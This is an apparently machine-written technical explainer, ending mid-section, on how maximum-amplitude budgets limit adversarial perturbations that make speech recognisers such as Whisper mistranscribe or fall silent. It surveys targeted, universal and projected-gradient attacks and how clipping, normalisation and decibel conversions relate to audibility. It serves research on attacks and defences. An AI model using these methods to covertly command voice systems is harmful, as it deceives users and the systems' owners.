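# Maximum-amplitude (L-infinity) budgets for adversarial perturbations of speech, and whether listeners can hear them

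## Digital speech, speech recognisers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation of speech is a small signal added to a recording to make a speech model get it wrong. If the original is a person saying "It's time for lunch!", the altered version should sound the same to listeners, but a transcription program might turn it into "unlock the front door". Researchers often limit the added signal by setting a maximum, written ε (epsilon), on how much any single number in the digital recording may change. The size of the largest change is the perturbation's L-infinity norm.

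The L-infinity budget came from research on images, where it limits the change to any one pixel. Whether it also limits what a person can hear depends on what the numbers in a recording represent, how they relate to loudness, and what a speech model does with them.

### From air pressure to a list of numbers

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns the variation into a changing voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at equal intervals. Each measurement is a sample: one number, giving the waveform's amplitude at one instant. Positive samples stand for pressure above the resting level and negative ones for pressure below it, so silence is a run of values at or near zero. (Papers on machine learning sometimes call a whole recording a "sample" too. For ε, only the single number matters.)

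Speech models usually take 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so a five-second recording is a list of 80,000 numbers (Hugging Face, *Introduction to audio data*). A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so 16 kHz audio can hold frequencies only up to 8 kHz. That is enough for most purposes, according to *Waveform*, a chapter of Aalto University's online speech-processing textbook. The most important information in speech lies between about 300 and 3,500 Hz, and although hissing consonants such as /s/ have substantial energy above 4 kHz, most of the energy stays below 8 kHz. A perturbation can occupy any frequencies up to 8 kHz, including those where the speech is weak.

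Computers store audio samples on two scales. In 16-bit integer audio, each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. In floating-point audio, each sample is a fraction between −1 and 1. Dividing an integer sample by 32,768 converts it to the floating-point scale. The largest amplitude a format can hold, called its full scale, is 32,768 for 16-bit integer audio (32,767 on the positive side) and 1.0 for floating-point audio.

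Comparing published attacks requires checking which scale their limits use. A limit of 0.01 in floating point allows each sample to move by about 328 integer steps, while a limit of 0.01 on the integer scale allows no movement at all. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the 2018 paper that first showed how to make recordings of ordinary speech transcribe as arbitrary chosen phrases, describes samples as 16-bit integers. Neural networks do their arithmetic in floating point, so software usually converts a file before it reaches the model. If the original came from a 16-bit file and the attacker also saves the result as 16-bit, rounding removes any change smaller than half a step, or about 0.000015 of full scale.

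### Peak, RMS level and the decibel

Two numbers commonly summarise how strong a signal is. The peak is the largest absolute value among its samples. The RMS (root mean square) level is a kind of average, found by squaring every sample, taking the mean, and then taking the square root. Without the squaring, the positive and negative halves of a wave would nearly cancel. For the four samples 0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0, the peak is 0.3 and the RMS level is about 0.19.

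The gap can be far wider than that. If a single sample in one second of digital silence is set to 0.5, the peak is 0.5 but the RMS level is only 0.004, because the average runs over 16,000 samples. A steady one-second tone with the same peak has an RMS level of 0.35. Over ordinary loudspeakers the first is a click and the second is a loud, continuous note, but any limit on the peak that allows one also allows the other. Loudness depends on power, which RMS measures, as well as on frequency and duration.

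Engineers usually state signal strength in decibels (dB), which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The difference in decibels between two amplitudes a and b is 20·log10(a/b). For two powers the factor is 10 instead of 20, which gives the same result because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. Doubling an amplitude adds about 6 dB and doubling a power adds about 3 dB, as Indiana University's *An Acoustics Primer* notes. Multiplying an amplitude by ten adds 20 dB. Because a decibel figure is a ratio, it can be interpreted only if the reference level is known.

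Inside a file, the usual reference is full scale, and the unit is then dBFS. Smith, in *Mathematics of the Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT), with Audio Applications*, gives the formula as 20·log10(A/Amax), where Amax is the maximum amplitude. The top of the scale is therefore 0 dBFS and everything quieter is negative. An amplitude of 0.5 is −6 dBFS, 0.1 is −20, 0.001 is −60, and a single 16-bit step is about −90. One can convert either a peak or an RMS level this way, and it pays to check which. The one-sample click has a peak of −6 dBFS and an RMS level of −48 dBFS. (Some engineers also shift the RMS scale by 3 dB, so that a full-scale pure tone reads 0 instead of −3.)

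Sound in air is measured in dB SPL (sound pressure level), relative to a reference pressure of 20 micropascals. The formula in Middle Tennessee State University's *Decibel Scales* has the same form, 20·log10(P/P0), where P0 is the reference pressure. Zero dB SPL is close to the faintest 1,000 Hz tone that people can hear. Hugging Face puts a normal speaking voice at a little under 60 dB and a rock concert at around 125 dB.

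Sample values in an audio file have no fixed conversion to sound pressure, which depends on the playback volume. Turning the volume up by 10 dB raises the sound pressure level of both the speech and the perturbation by 10 dB without changing the file. Designers of audio compression have the same difficulty when they try to keep errors below what a listener can hear. O'Reilly's *Absolute Threshold of Hearing*, a section of a textbook on audio coding, notes that designers don't know the actual playback level in advance.

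The film industry has a convention that links digital level to sound pressure level. Hydrogenaudio's *Replay Gain*, a proposal for evening out the loudness of music files, describes it. A test noise at −20 dB relative to a full-scale tone should come out of the loudspeaker at 83 dB SPL, which the proposal calls a comfortable average listening level. At that volume setting, the same noise at −60 dB comes out at 43 dB SPL, well above the nominal threshold of hearing. With the volume 40 dB lower, it comes out at 3 dB SPL. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that anything below −60 dB is generally inaudible "unless you really crank up the volume". On the film industry's figures, the rule can fail without an extreme volume setting, at least when nothing louder is playing at the same time.

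### What a speech recogniser does

A speech recogniser takes a waveform and returns text. Individual samples carry almost no information about words, so the first stage condenses them into a shorter sequence of richer descriptions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two ways to do this. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, computes spectral features by a fixed procedure. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a 25-millisecond window of audio and computes the logarithm of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly in line with human hearing. Thirty seconds of audio become 3,000 frames. HuBERT, a model that learns mostly from untranscribed speech, instead passes raw 16 kHz samples through seven layers of learned filters, which shorten the sequence 320-fold, to one description every 20 milliseconds.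 In both designs, a larger neural network then converts the sequence into probabilities for letters or pieces of words, and a decoding step picks the text.

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate, roughly the percentage of words they get wrong. Jurafsky and Martin list rates from around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded with distant microphones. A wholly wrong transcript of clean read speech is therefore very unlikely to be an ordinary mistake.

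An attack exploits the way these systems learn. During training, a program compares the model's output with the correct text and computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct text a high probability. It then applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through every layer to find how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. This works because every step from input to loss is differentiable, or nearly so.

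The calculation can also be carried back past the weights to the input, where it gives one number for each sample, the rate at which the loss would change if that sample rose slightly. A five-second clip has 80,000 of these numbers. If a model starts from spectral features, the calculation must also pass through the steps that compute them, which earlier researchers had found difficult. Carlini and Wagner managed this for Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recogniser that turned the waveform into 50 spectral frames a second. An attacker can then use these numbers to adjust the recording while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

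### Kinds of attack

In this section, x is the original recording and δ (delta) is the perturbation, so the attacked recording is x + δ. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on software that identifies who is talking, defines an adversarial example as an input that looks normal to people but makes the model misbehave. Some older attacks on voice assistants ignored the requirement to seem normal and used synthesised commands that sounded like noise. Others met it by using frequencies too high to hear. A perturbation is instead added to an existing recording and has to leave it sounding the same.

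In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output. Let x be a recording of "It's time for lunch!" and let the target be "unlock the front door". The attacker starts with δ at or near zero and computes the loss between the model's output and the target text. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each sample to lower that loss. The attacker makes the adjustment, recomputes the loss and gradient, and repeats until the model returns the target. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 rounds, and a single example took about an hour on one graphics card of the time. They gave each of 100 recordings ten wrong transcriptions as targets, and the attack succeeded every time, with success defined as a letter-for-letter match. They also altered clips of classical music so that the model transcribed them as sentences, and altered speech so that the model transcribed nothing.

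An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, such as transcribing "It's time for lunch" as "It's time for launch". Carlini and Wagner thought such attacks were usually uninteresting for speech, since an attacker gains little from turning "sentence" into "sentense". This objection is weaker when the attack garbles most of the words, so researchers tend to report how much the word error rate rises.

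Either kind can also be universal, meaning that one δ is intended to work on many different recordings. Lan and colleagues note that an attacker can add such a perturbation to any recording without further computation, which makes attacks on live speech more practical. But the attacker cannot fit the perturbation to a particular sentence, and so cannot place it where loud sounds would hide it (an effect called masking).

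Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the exact gradient from them, while a black-box attacker can only submit recordings and look at the results. Anyone can get white-box access to Whisper by downloading the weights, which OpenAI has published. Besides white-box access, Carlini and Wagner assumed that the altered file goes straight into the model. Playing the file through a loudspeaker into a microphone adds noise and echoes, so the model no longer receives the samples the attacker chose, and the attack becomes harder.

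Researchers can check whether an attack changes the model's output by running the recogniser and reading the text. Checking whether listeners notice the perturbation is much harder, because people differ in their hearing, headphones and volume settings, and no one can ask a panel of listeners for a verdict after each of 5,000 rounds. Researchers therefore compute a number from δ and keep it small. Carlini and Wagner measured the peak because most image researchers had settled on the equivalent for pixels. They granted that it might not be a perfect measure of distortion, but held that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how small the perturbation must be. Lan and colleagues list a limit on the norm of δ among their measures of imperceptibility, and list human listening tests separately as the most direct measure. Researchers usually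 use ε as a stand-in for whether listeners notice the perturbation, so it matters how closely the two match.

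## The maximum-amplitude bound and how clipping enforces it

If δᵢ is the change to sample i, the perturbation's L-infinity norm is ‖δ‖∞ = max|δᵢ|. An L-infinity budget requires ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every sample. With ε = 0.002, a sample of 0.30 can become anything from 0.298 to 0.302, a change of up to about 65 steps in either direction in a 16-bit file. The limit is the same during a shouted vowel as during a pause between words.

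### A box around the recording

A recording of two samples can be plotted as a point, with the first sample as the horizontal coordinate and the second as the vertical one. The attacked recordings within the budget fill a square centred on that point, with sides of length 2ε. With three samples, they fill a cube, and with a five-second recording at 16 kHz, they fill a box in 80,000 dimensions. In every case, each sample can change by up to ε in either direction, regardless of how much the others change.

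At a corner of the box, every sample has moved by the full ε, so the RMS level of the perturbation is also ε, the highest that the budget allows. An attacker has no reason under this bound to avoid the corners, because the peak is the same whether one sample reaches ε or all 80,000 do.

The usual alternative is a limit on the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which measures total energy. Changing each of the 80,000 samples in a five-second clip by ε = 0.002, up or down, gives an L2 norm of 0.002 × √80,000, or about 0.57. An L2 limit of 0.57 would allow that perturbation, but it would also allow a change of 0.02 in each of 800 consecutive samples (a twentieth of a second), or a change of 0.57 in a single sample. An L-infinity budget of 0.002 rules out both of these larger changes.

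An L2 limit caps the perturbation's total energy regardless of the recording's length, while an L-infinity budget allows twice the energy in a recording twice as long. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) uses an L2 limit, unlike attacks whose L-infinity limit permits equally large changes across the whole signal.

### Why clipping finds the nearest allowed point

An attacker's search for a better perturbation δ often lands outside the box, and the attacker then has to bring δ back in. The natural choice is projection, which moves δ to the closest allowed point and so undoes the least progress.

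Clipping a proposed δ to the budget projects it onto the box. The projection is the allowed point p that minimises the squared distance to δ, which is the sum of (δᵢ − pᵢ)² over all samples. Each term involves only one sample, and the limit on each sample is independent of the others, so the terms can be minimised separately. The best pᵢ is δᵢ if δᵢ is between −ε and ε, ε if δᵢ is too high, and −ε if it is too low.

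Suppose ε = 0.002 and the search has reached δ = (0.003, 0.001). Clipping gives (0.002, 0.001), which is 0.001 from δ. Scaling the whole perturbation down by a third would also satisfy the budget, but the result, (0.002, 0.00067), is slightly farther from δ because it needlessly reduces the second value.

Under an L2 limit, the correct projection leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is within the limit and otherwise scales every sample down by the same factor. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* gives the formula as ε·z / max(ε, ‖z‖₂), where z is the proposed perturbation and ε is the limit. Rescaling keeps the shape of the waveform, while clipping flattens its highest crests and deepest troughs and leaves the rest unchanged.

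### One round of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, a method that audio researchers took over from work on images, combines clipping with the gradient of the loss. In its simplest form, each round has three operations:

1. Move each sample by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign.
2. Clip δ to the budget.
3. Clip x + δ to the valid range.

The first operation uses only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each sample separately. For a small move, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for sample i and δᵢ is the change to that sample. If no sample may move by more than a step s, the sum is largest when every sample moves by s, up if gᵢ is positive and down if it is negative. A sample whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than its neighbour's moves just as far, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the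 others can move.

The table follows three samples through one round of an untargeted attack, with a step of 0.001, gradient signs (+, −, +) and ε = 0.002. The attacker wants the loss to rise, so the samples move with the gradient. (In a targeted attack the loss has to fall, so the samples move against the gradient. Hence "descent".)

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording, x | 0.3000 | −0.0200 | 0.9990 |
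| δ at the start of the round | 0.0015 | −0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| δ after the step | 0.0025 | −0.0028 | 0.0020 |
| δ after clipping to the budget | 0.0020 | −0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| x + δ | 0.3020 | −0.0220 | 1.0010 |
| x + δ after clipping to the valid range | 0.3020 | −0.0220 | 1.0000 |
| Effective change to x | 0.0020 | −0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The first two samples exceed the budget, and the first clip brings them back to its edge. The third is within the budget, but its value of 1.0010 exceeds the format's maximum, so the second clip reduces it to 1.0000, leaving an effective change of only 0.001. That sample was already at full scale when the round began, so the step left it unchanged. If a program clips only the sum and keeps 0.0020 in its stored copy of δ, measuring that copy will overstate the change.

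Clipping to the valid range cannot push a sample outside the budget. The original sample x is within the range, so if x + δ falls outside it, clipping moves it towards x. For the same reason, clipping to the budget and clipping to the valid range give the same result in either order. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines the two clips into one formula for the attacked sample x′: max{min{x′, 1, x + ε}, −1, x − ε}. The min applies both upper limits, and the max applies both lower limits.

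The example takes its budget of 0.002 and its largest step of 0.001 from Chen and colleagues, who attacked software that identifies speakers by voice. They had only black-box access, so in each round they made 50 copies of the recording with slightly different random noise, submitted them all, and estimated the gradient from how the scores varied. They then kept only the signs of the estimate and clipped as usual. Projected gradient descent therefore works without white-box access, but it requires more queries.

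One round is seldom enough. Carlini and Wagner tried the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. The loss at first fell faster than along the straight line to a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off, well short of the target text. A single step could still produce untargeted errors. Over many rounds, the attacker can adjust the direction of each step, because the gradient changes as the recording does. If the gradient at a sample keeps the same sign, the perturbation there goes from 0 to the edge of the example's budget in two steps and stays at the edge, so repeated sign steps tend to push the whole perturbation towards the corners of the box.

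A universal perturbation is built up over many recordings, so the clip has to limit the running total. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) worked through 5,000 recordings in turn. Whenever the current perturbation v failed to garble a recording, they searched for a small addition r that would, added it to v, and clipped the total. Because the limit applies to v + r, later recordings can change the perturbation but can't push its amplitude past the limit. Raising the limit helped up to a point. With limits of 100, 300 and 400 in 16-bit units, the attack succeeded on 56%, 89% and 88% of unseen recordings. An attack counted as successful if the edits to the transcript amounted to more than half the original's length in characters.

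### Bounds that shrink after each success

With a fixed ε, the attacker chooses the budget first and then tests whether the attack works. Carlini and Wagner instead searched for the smallest peak amplitude at which the attack still worked.

Their first formulation minimised the peak directly, together with the loss. They report that this kind of search often oscillates around a solution without settling. The peak is hard to minimise because it depends only on the largest sample. Reducing any other sample doesn't lower the peak, and as soon as the search reduces the largest one, another becomes the largest.

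The working version of the attack constrains the peak of the perturbation δ instead of including it in the quantity to minimise. The search minimises the energy of δ plus a constant c times the loss, while keeping dB_x(δ), the peak of δ relative to the peak of the speech, below a threshold τ. The attack begins with τ large enough to make success easy. Each time it finds a perturbation that produces the target text, it lowers τ and resumes from that perturbation, until it can find no further solution. The peak of the speech is fixed for any one recording, so lowering τ is the same as lowering the maximum-amplitude bound ε.

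When an attack shrinks the bound as it runs, the final peak depends on how good the search is. Carlini and Wagner showed this by changing only the loss. Their first loss kept rewarding changes to characters that the model already had right. With "ABCD" as the target and "ABCX" as the current output, it still rewarded making the A more A-like. Their second loss stopped rewarding a character once it was the most likely one. On the same recordings, this lowered the average final peak by 7 dB, to a little under half. However, the new perturbations worked reliably only against a simple decoder that takes the most likely character in every frame. The final peak from a shrinking-bound attack is therefore an upper limit on the peak an attacker needs, and a better search may lower it.

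In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) used a close variant to test a defence that transforms the incoming audio, for example by filtering it, and raises an alarm if the transcript changes much. Their attack had to make the model return the target text both before and after the transformation. It took sign steps of 10 in 16-bit units, clipped the perturbation to a bound of 500 (0.015 of full scale), and then multiplied it by a factor. The factor started at 1 and fell by a fifth after each success, so the largest possible peak fell from 500 to 400, then 320, and to about 54 after ten successes (500 × 0.8¹⁰).

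Multiplying after the clip differs slightly from lowering the bound, because it shrinks every sample instead of trimming only those that exceed the bound. In the printed algorithm, the shrunken perturbation also replaces the old one, so the next round multiplies it again even without a new success. If the algorithm is followed literally, this shrinks the perturbation much more. With a factor of 0.8, a sample that the gradient pushes up by 10 in every round would settle at 40, far below the nominal limit of 400.

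The final peaks varied widely with the task. The average was 81 against the undefended recogniser, roughly what eight successes would give, so reporting only that the attack "used a bound of 500" would overstate that peak by a factor of six. The average was 92 when the attack also had to survive filtering and 342 when it had to survive a reduction in the sampling rate. The attack never succeeded on both counts against the two strongest transformations, which both rebuild the audio from a compressed description of speech, and the peak stayed at 500.

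Carlini and Wagner's formula penalises the energy of δ, but Hussain and colleagues report in *WaveGuard* that the published code omits this penalty by default. Without it, only the bound pulls the samples of δ back towards zero.

### Staying inside without clipping

An attacker can also enforce the bound by writing the perturbation as δ = ε·tanh(w) and adjusting w freely. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so δ always lies between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.002, w = 0 gives no change, w = 1 gives δ = 0.00152 and w = 3 gives δ = 0.00199.

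*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) uses this form, citing its smooth gradients and the risk that gradients vanish with hard clipping. That risk exists when the gradient is computed through the clip, because beyond the limit the output stops changing with the input. In the three-operation round above, the clip comes after the gradient is computed and doesn't block it. Tanh has a milder form of the same problem. At w = 3, δ responds to a change in w only about 1% as strongly as at w = 0. Both methods enforce the same budget, so the choice between them depends on how well the search runs with each.

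A paper can use tanh without setting a perturbation budget. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) uses it to keep the attacked recording within the valid range, without limiting the perturbation. The paper also has a constant ε, with a suggested value of 0.0000001, but this only prevents the inverse of tanh from becoming infinite.

Another approach leaves the speech unchanged and puts the adversarial audio before it. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second segment (10,240 samples) that makes Whisper end its transcript before writing any words. They trained a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models, and each worked on its own model for more than 97% of test recordings. After every update, they clamped the segment's samples to a maximum amplitude of 0.02.

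The arithmetic is the same as for clipping to the budget, but the box is now centred on silence, and ε limits the amplitude of a separate sound. The usual definition, which limits the sample-by-sample difference between the original and attacked recordings, would make no sense here because every word now starts 0.64 seconds later. That difference could be as large as the speech itself, even though the attacker has not altered any of the speech samples.

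### What later processing does to the bound

Clipping guarantees only that its immediate output meets the budget. Software may then rescale, round, filter or compress that output before it reaches a model or a listener. The table shows how much of the guarantee still holds after these operations if δ met the budget beforehand.

| Operation | Peak of δ still at most ε? | Ratio of δ to the speech unchanged? |
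|---|---|---|
| Copying or lossless compression | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping to the valid range | Yes | No, but it can only fall |
| Volume change, including peak normalisation | No | Yes |
| Rounding to 16 bits | To within half a step | Nearly, if ε is many steps |
| Filtering, resampling or MP3 compression | Not in general | Not in general |
| Playback and re-recording | No | No |

Peak normalisation, which multiplies a whole recording by the factor that brings its highest peak to full scale, makes the largest difference to the numbers. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026; a different Hussain from the lead author of *WaveGuard*) attacks models that take in sound, video and text together. Its software clips δ to the budget after each update, but then divides x + δ by its own peak before passing it to the model.

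If speech with a peak of 0.25 and a perturbation with a peak of ε = 0.02 reach their peaks at the same point and with the same sign, the combined peak is 0.27, and normalisation multiplies everything by 1/0.27, or about 3.7. The perturbation's peak rises to 0.074, above the stated budget of 0.02. The speech peak rises to 0.93, so the perturbation remains at 8% of the speech peak, or about −22 dB. Hussain and colleagues, in *SOUNDBREAK*, justify normalisation as a way to prevent overflow while preserving the perturbation's relative contribution, which it does. But the ε they report applies before normalisation, so it isn't directly comparable with an ε for audio that hasn't been rescaled.

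The normalisation factor can also be below 1. Their budgets run from 0.3 to 1.0, and at 1.0 the perturbation may fill the format's entire range. The same speech with a perturbation peaking at 1.0 could reach 1.25, and normalisation would then scale both down by a fifth. Clipping would instead cut off only the samples that exceed the valid range and leave the others unchanged.

Rounding to 16 bits barely affects the bound, because it moves each sample by at most half a step. A budget of 0.002 is 65.5 steps, so a sample at the edge may round to 66 steps, or 0.00201. An attacker who wants the bound to hold exactly in the saved file can choose a budget that is a whole number of steps. Coarser rounding can move samples much further. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain and colleagues tested a transformation that reduces each sample to 6 bits, or 64 levels. This can move a sample by about 0.016, slightly more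 than the bound of 500 16-bit steps at which their own attack began.

A filter combines each sample with its neighbours, so its output can exceed the limit even if every input sample is within it. Speech software often begins by subtracting 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, to strengthen the high frequencies. If δ alternates between 0.002 and −0.002, the result alternates between about 0.0039 and −0.0039, almost double the budget. This filter also weakens the low frequencies, where speech has most of its energy, so the ratio of speech to perturbation changes as well. A filter that removes high frequencies would nearly eliminate the same perturbation.

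Resampling can push a perturbation over the limit, because the continuous wave that the samples represent can rise higher between two samples than at either of them. The repeating pattern 0.002, 0.002, −0.002, −0.002 stays within a budget of 0.002, but the smooth wave through those points is a 4,000 Hz tone with a peak of 0.0028. Converting the file to a higher sampling rate can produce samples at that peak, 3 dB over the limit. Converting it to a lower rate removes the highest frequencies from both the speech and the perturbation, and the perturbation may lose much more than the speech does.

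Processing that changes the perturbation may also stop it from working, so an attacker who expects such processing needs a larger budget. Carlini and Wagner found that a little random noise could stop their ordinary examples from working. Making an example withstand noise at −30 dB raised the perturbation by about 10 dB, to roughly three times its original amplitude. Making it survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB, to between five and six times.

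Playback changes the volume of the audio and filters it through the loudspeaker, room and microphone. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working after playback. Chen and colleagues permitted larger changes to the samples to account for it. Raina and colleagues see a practical reason to avoid very small values of ε, since low-level background noise could contaminate the segment.

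## What a value of ε means in decibels

A budget ε is a fraction of full scale, so its level in dBFS is 20·log10(ε). An ε of 0.002 is −54 dBFS, and each tenfold increase adds 20 dB, which puts 0.02 at −34 dBFS and 0.2 at −14 dBFS. These are the highest peaks the perturbation may reach. How strong it can be relative to the speech also depends on the speech level.

Dividing a budget in 16-bit integer steps by 32,768 gives it as a fraction of full scale, which in decibels means subtracting 90.3 dB. The smallest and largest budgets that Neekhara and colleagues tried, 100 and 400, are 0.0031 and 0.0122 of full scale, or −50.3 and −38.3 dBFS. Multiplying by 32,768 converts fractions back to integer steps, so 0.02 is about 655 steps and 0.2 is about 6,554. Some software divides by 32,767 instead, which changes the result by less than a thousandth of a decibel.

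### The lowest signal-to-noise ratio a budget allows

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech x with the power of the perturbation δ, so a higher SNR means a weaker perturbation relative to the speech. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) defines it as 10·log10(Pₓ/P_δ) and uses it to measure imperceptibility, together with a score that simulates human hearing. Power is the mean squared sample value, so the SNR also equals 20·log10(RMS(x)/RMS(δ)).

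Under an L-infinity budget, no squared sample of δ exceeds ε², so their mean can't either. Hence RMS(δ) ≤ ε, and it follows that

SNR ≥ 20·log10(RMS(x)/ε).

This is the only guarantee that ε gives about average strength, and it depends on the recording. If the speech has an RMS level of 0.05 and ε = 0.002, the speech's RMS level is at least 25 times the perturbation's, so the SNR is at least 28 dB. The table adds the larger budgets and a quieter recording with an RMS level of 0.01.

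| ε | Peak limit in dBFS | Lowest possible SNR, speech RMS 0.05 | Lowest possible SNR, speech RMS 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −54 | 28 dB | 14 dB |
| 0.02 | −34 | 8 dB | −6 dB |
| 0.2 | −14 | −12 dB | −26 dB |

A negative SNR means that the perturbation has more power than the speech. At −12 dB it has about 16 times as much, and at −26 dB about 400 times. Reducing the speech's amplitude by a factor of five lowers the SNR by 14 dB at every budget, because the perturbation's limit stays the same.

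Adding five seconds of digital silence to five seconds of speech halves the recording's average power and lowers the guaranteed SNR by 3 dB, although the speech is exactly as loud as before. The inequality also holds for any stretch of the recording taken separately. In a pause with a background RMS level of 0.001, a budget of 0.002 guarantees an SNR of only −6 dB.

Researchers can also start from a target SNR and calculate ε from it. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) uses an SNR threshold to set a separate L-infinity bound for each utterance, instead of using one ε for all of them. Rearranging the inequality gives ε = RMS(x)/10^(SNR/20). Guaranteeing 30 dB requires an ε of about 0.0016 (52 integer steps) for speech with an RMS level of 0.05, and about 0.0003 (10 steps) for speech at 0.01.

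The formula uses the RMS level of the speech, which is easy to confuse with its L2 norm. For a five-second recording at 16 kHz, the L2 norm is √80,000 (about 283) times the RMS level, so using the L2 norm by mistake would raise the budget by 49 dB.

An L2 limit on the perturbation can be converted to an SNR using the L2 norm of the speech. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) fixes an SNR and sets the L2 limit for each input to ‖x‖₂/10^(SNR/20), but for L-infinity attacks it chooses ε directly. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, call SNR a more natural measure for audio than norm bounds and show that a given SNR corresponds to a particular L2 norm. For one recording, every perturbation at the L2 limit therefore has the same SNR, which is the lowest the limit allows. An L-infinity budget also sets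 a lowest possible SNR, but a perturbation whose peak amplitude reaches ε can have a much higher one.

### Perturbations at the floor and far above it

How close a perturbation comes to the floor depends on how much time it spends near ±ε. The next table compares four perturbations, each with a peak of exactly 0.02, added to five seconds of speech with an RMS level of 0.05.

| Perturbation | RMS level | SNR |
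|---|---|---|
| +0.02 or −0.02 at every sample | 0.02 | 8 dB |
| Steady tone | 0.014 | 11 dB |
| Random values spread evenly from −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.012 | 13 dB |
| One sample at 0.02, all others zero | 0.00007 | 57 dB |

The first row reaches the bound. The click in the last row has the same L-infinity norm with 80,000 times less energy.

Attacks built from sign steps tend to resemble the first row, and the fast gradient sign method has essentially the lowest SNR possible for a given ε. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output can stay well below the budget. *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) measured the average SNR of three L-infinity attacks at budgets from 0.0005 to 0.005. Carlini's attack, which searches this way, had an SNR about 30 dB higher than the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient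 descent. The paper tentatively attributes the gap to this difference in method.

Thirty decibels is a large gap for attacks with the same nominal budgets. If a perturbation fills its budget, going from the smallest of those budgets to the largest would change its SNR by only 20 dB. A reader who knows ε but not the attack can therefore make a larger error in estimating the SNR than one who uses the wrong ε from the same list.

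The shape of the perturbation also matters when researchers compare it with random noise. Neekhara and colleagues found uniform random noise much less effective than their universal perturbations at the same peak amplitude. But the noise may have had up to 4.8 dB less power, because uniform noise has an RMS level 4.8 dB below its peak, while a perturbation that stays at ±ε throughout has an RMS level equal to its peak.

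### Carlini and Wagner's peak ratio

Carlini and Wagner wanted a figure relative to the speech, and they compared peak with peak. They define the level of a signal as dB(x) = maxᵢ 20·log10(xᵢ), where xᵢ has to mean the absolute value of the sample, since a negative number has no real logarithm. The distortion is the difference between the two levels:

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x).

The perturbation's peak level relative to the speech's peak, in decibels, is 20·log10(‖δ‖∞/‖x‖∞). It is negative whenever the perturbation's peak is lower than the speech's. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation, whereas a higher SNR means a quieter one.

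Their first attack produced the chosen phrases with a mean distortion of −31 dB. Since 10^(−31/20) is 0.028, the perturbation's peak was typically about 2.8% of the speech's peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, or from about 18% of the speech's peak down to 0.6%, a more than 30-fold range.

The improved loss lowered the mean to −38 dB (1.3%). The figure also depended on the task. Making the model transcribe classical music clips as sentences took −20 dB (10%), and embedding text at the model's maximum of 50 characters a second took −18 dB (13%). Making the model transcribe nothing was easiest, at less than −45 dB. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the required peak by about 0.1 dB, so a phrase 20 characters longer needed a peak about a quarter higher.

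Converting dB_x(δ) back into ε requires the peak of the speech. If that peak is 0.5, then −31 dB means a perturbation peak of 0.014, and if it is 0.05, the answer is 0.0014. Carlini and Wagner's averages don't include the peaks of their recordings, but Neekhara and colleagues, who used the same collection of volunteer recordings (Mozilla's Common Voice), give both the budget and the mean dB_x:

| Budget in integer steps | Budget in dBFS | Mean dB_x on the test set |
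|---|---|---|
| 100 | −50.3 | −41.9 |
| 200 | −44.3 | −35.8 |
| 300 | −40.8 | −32.3 |
| 400 | −38.3 | −29.8 |

The last two columns differ by about 8.5 dB in every row, which suggests that the perturbations reached their budgets. If they did, the speech peaked on average at −8.5 dBFS, or 0.38 of full scale. If Carlini and Wagner's recordings peaked at about the same level, their figure of −31 dB would correspond to an ε of roughly 0.011, or 350 integer steps.

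### Why a peak ratio isn't loudness

Carlini and Wagner describe −31 dB as roughly the difference between the ambient noise in a quiet room and a person talking, and Neekhara and colleagues say the same of −32 dB. This comparison mixes two kinds of level, because sound levels in rooms are averages over time, while dB_x(δ) depends on one sample each of the speech and the perturbation.

Speech is much more uneven than many perturbations. A recording with an RMS level of 0.05 might well peak at 0.5, ten times higher, because a few strong vowels tower over everything else. The ratio of peak to RMS level, known as the crest factor, is then 20 dB. For a perturbation that stays at ±ε it is 0 dB. The two measures are linked by the crest factors C:

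SNR = −dB_x(δ) − C(x) + C(δ).

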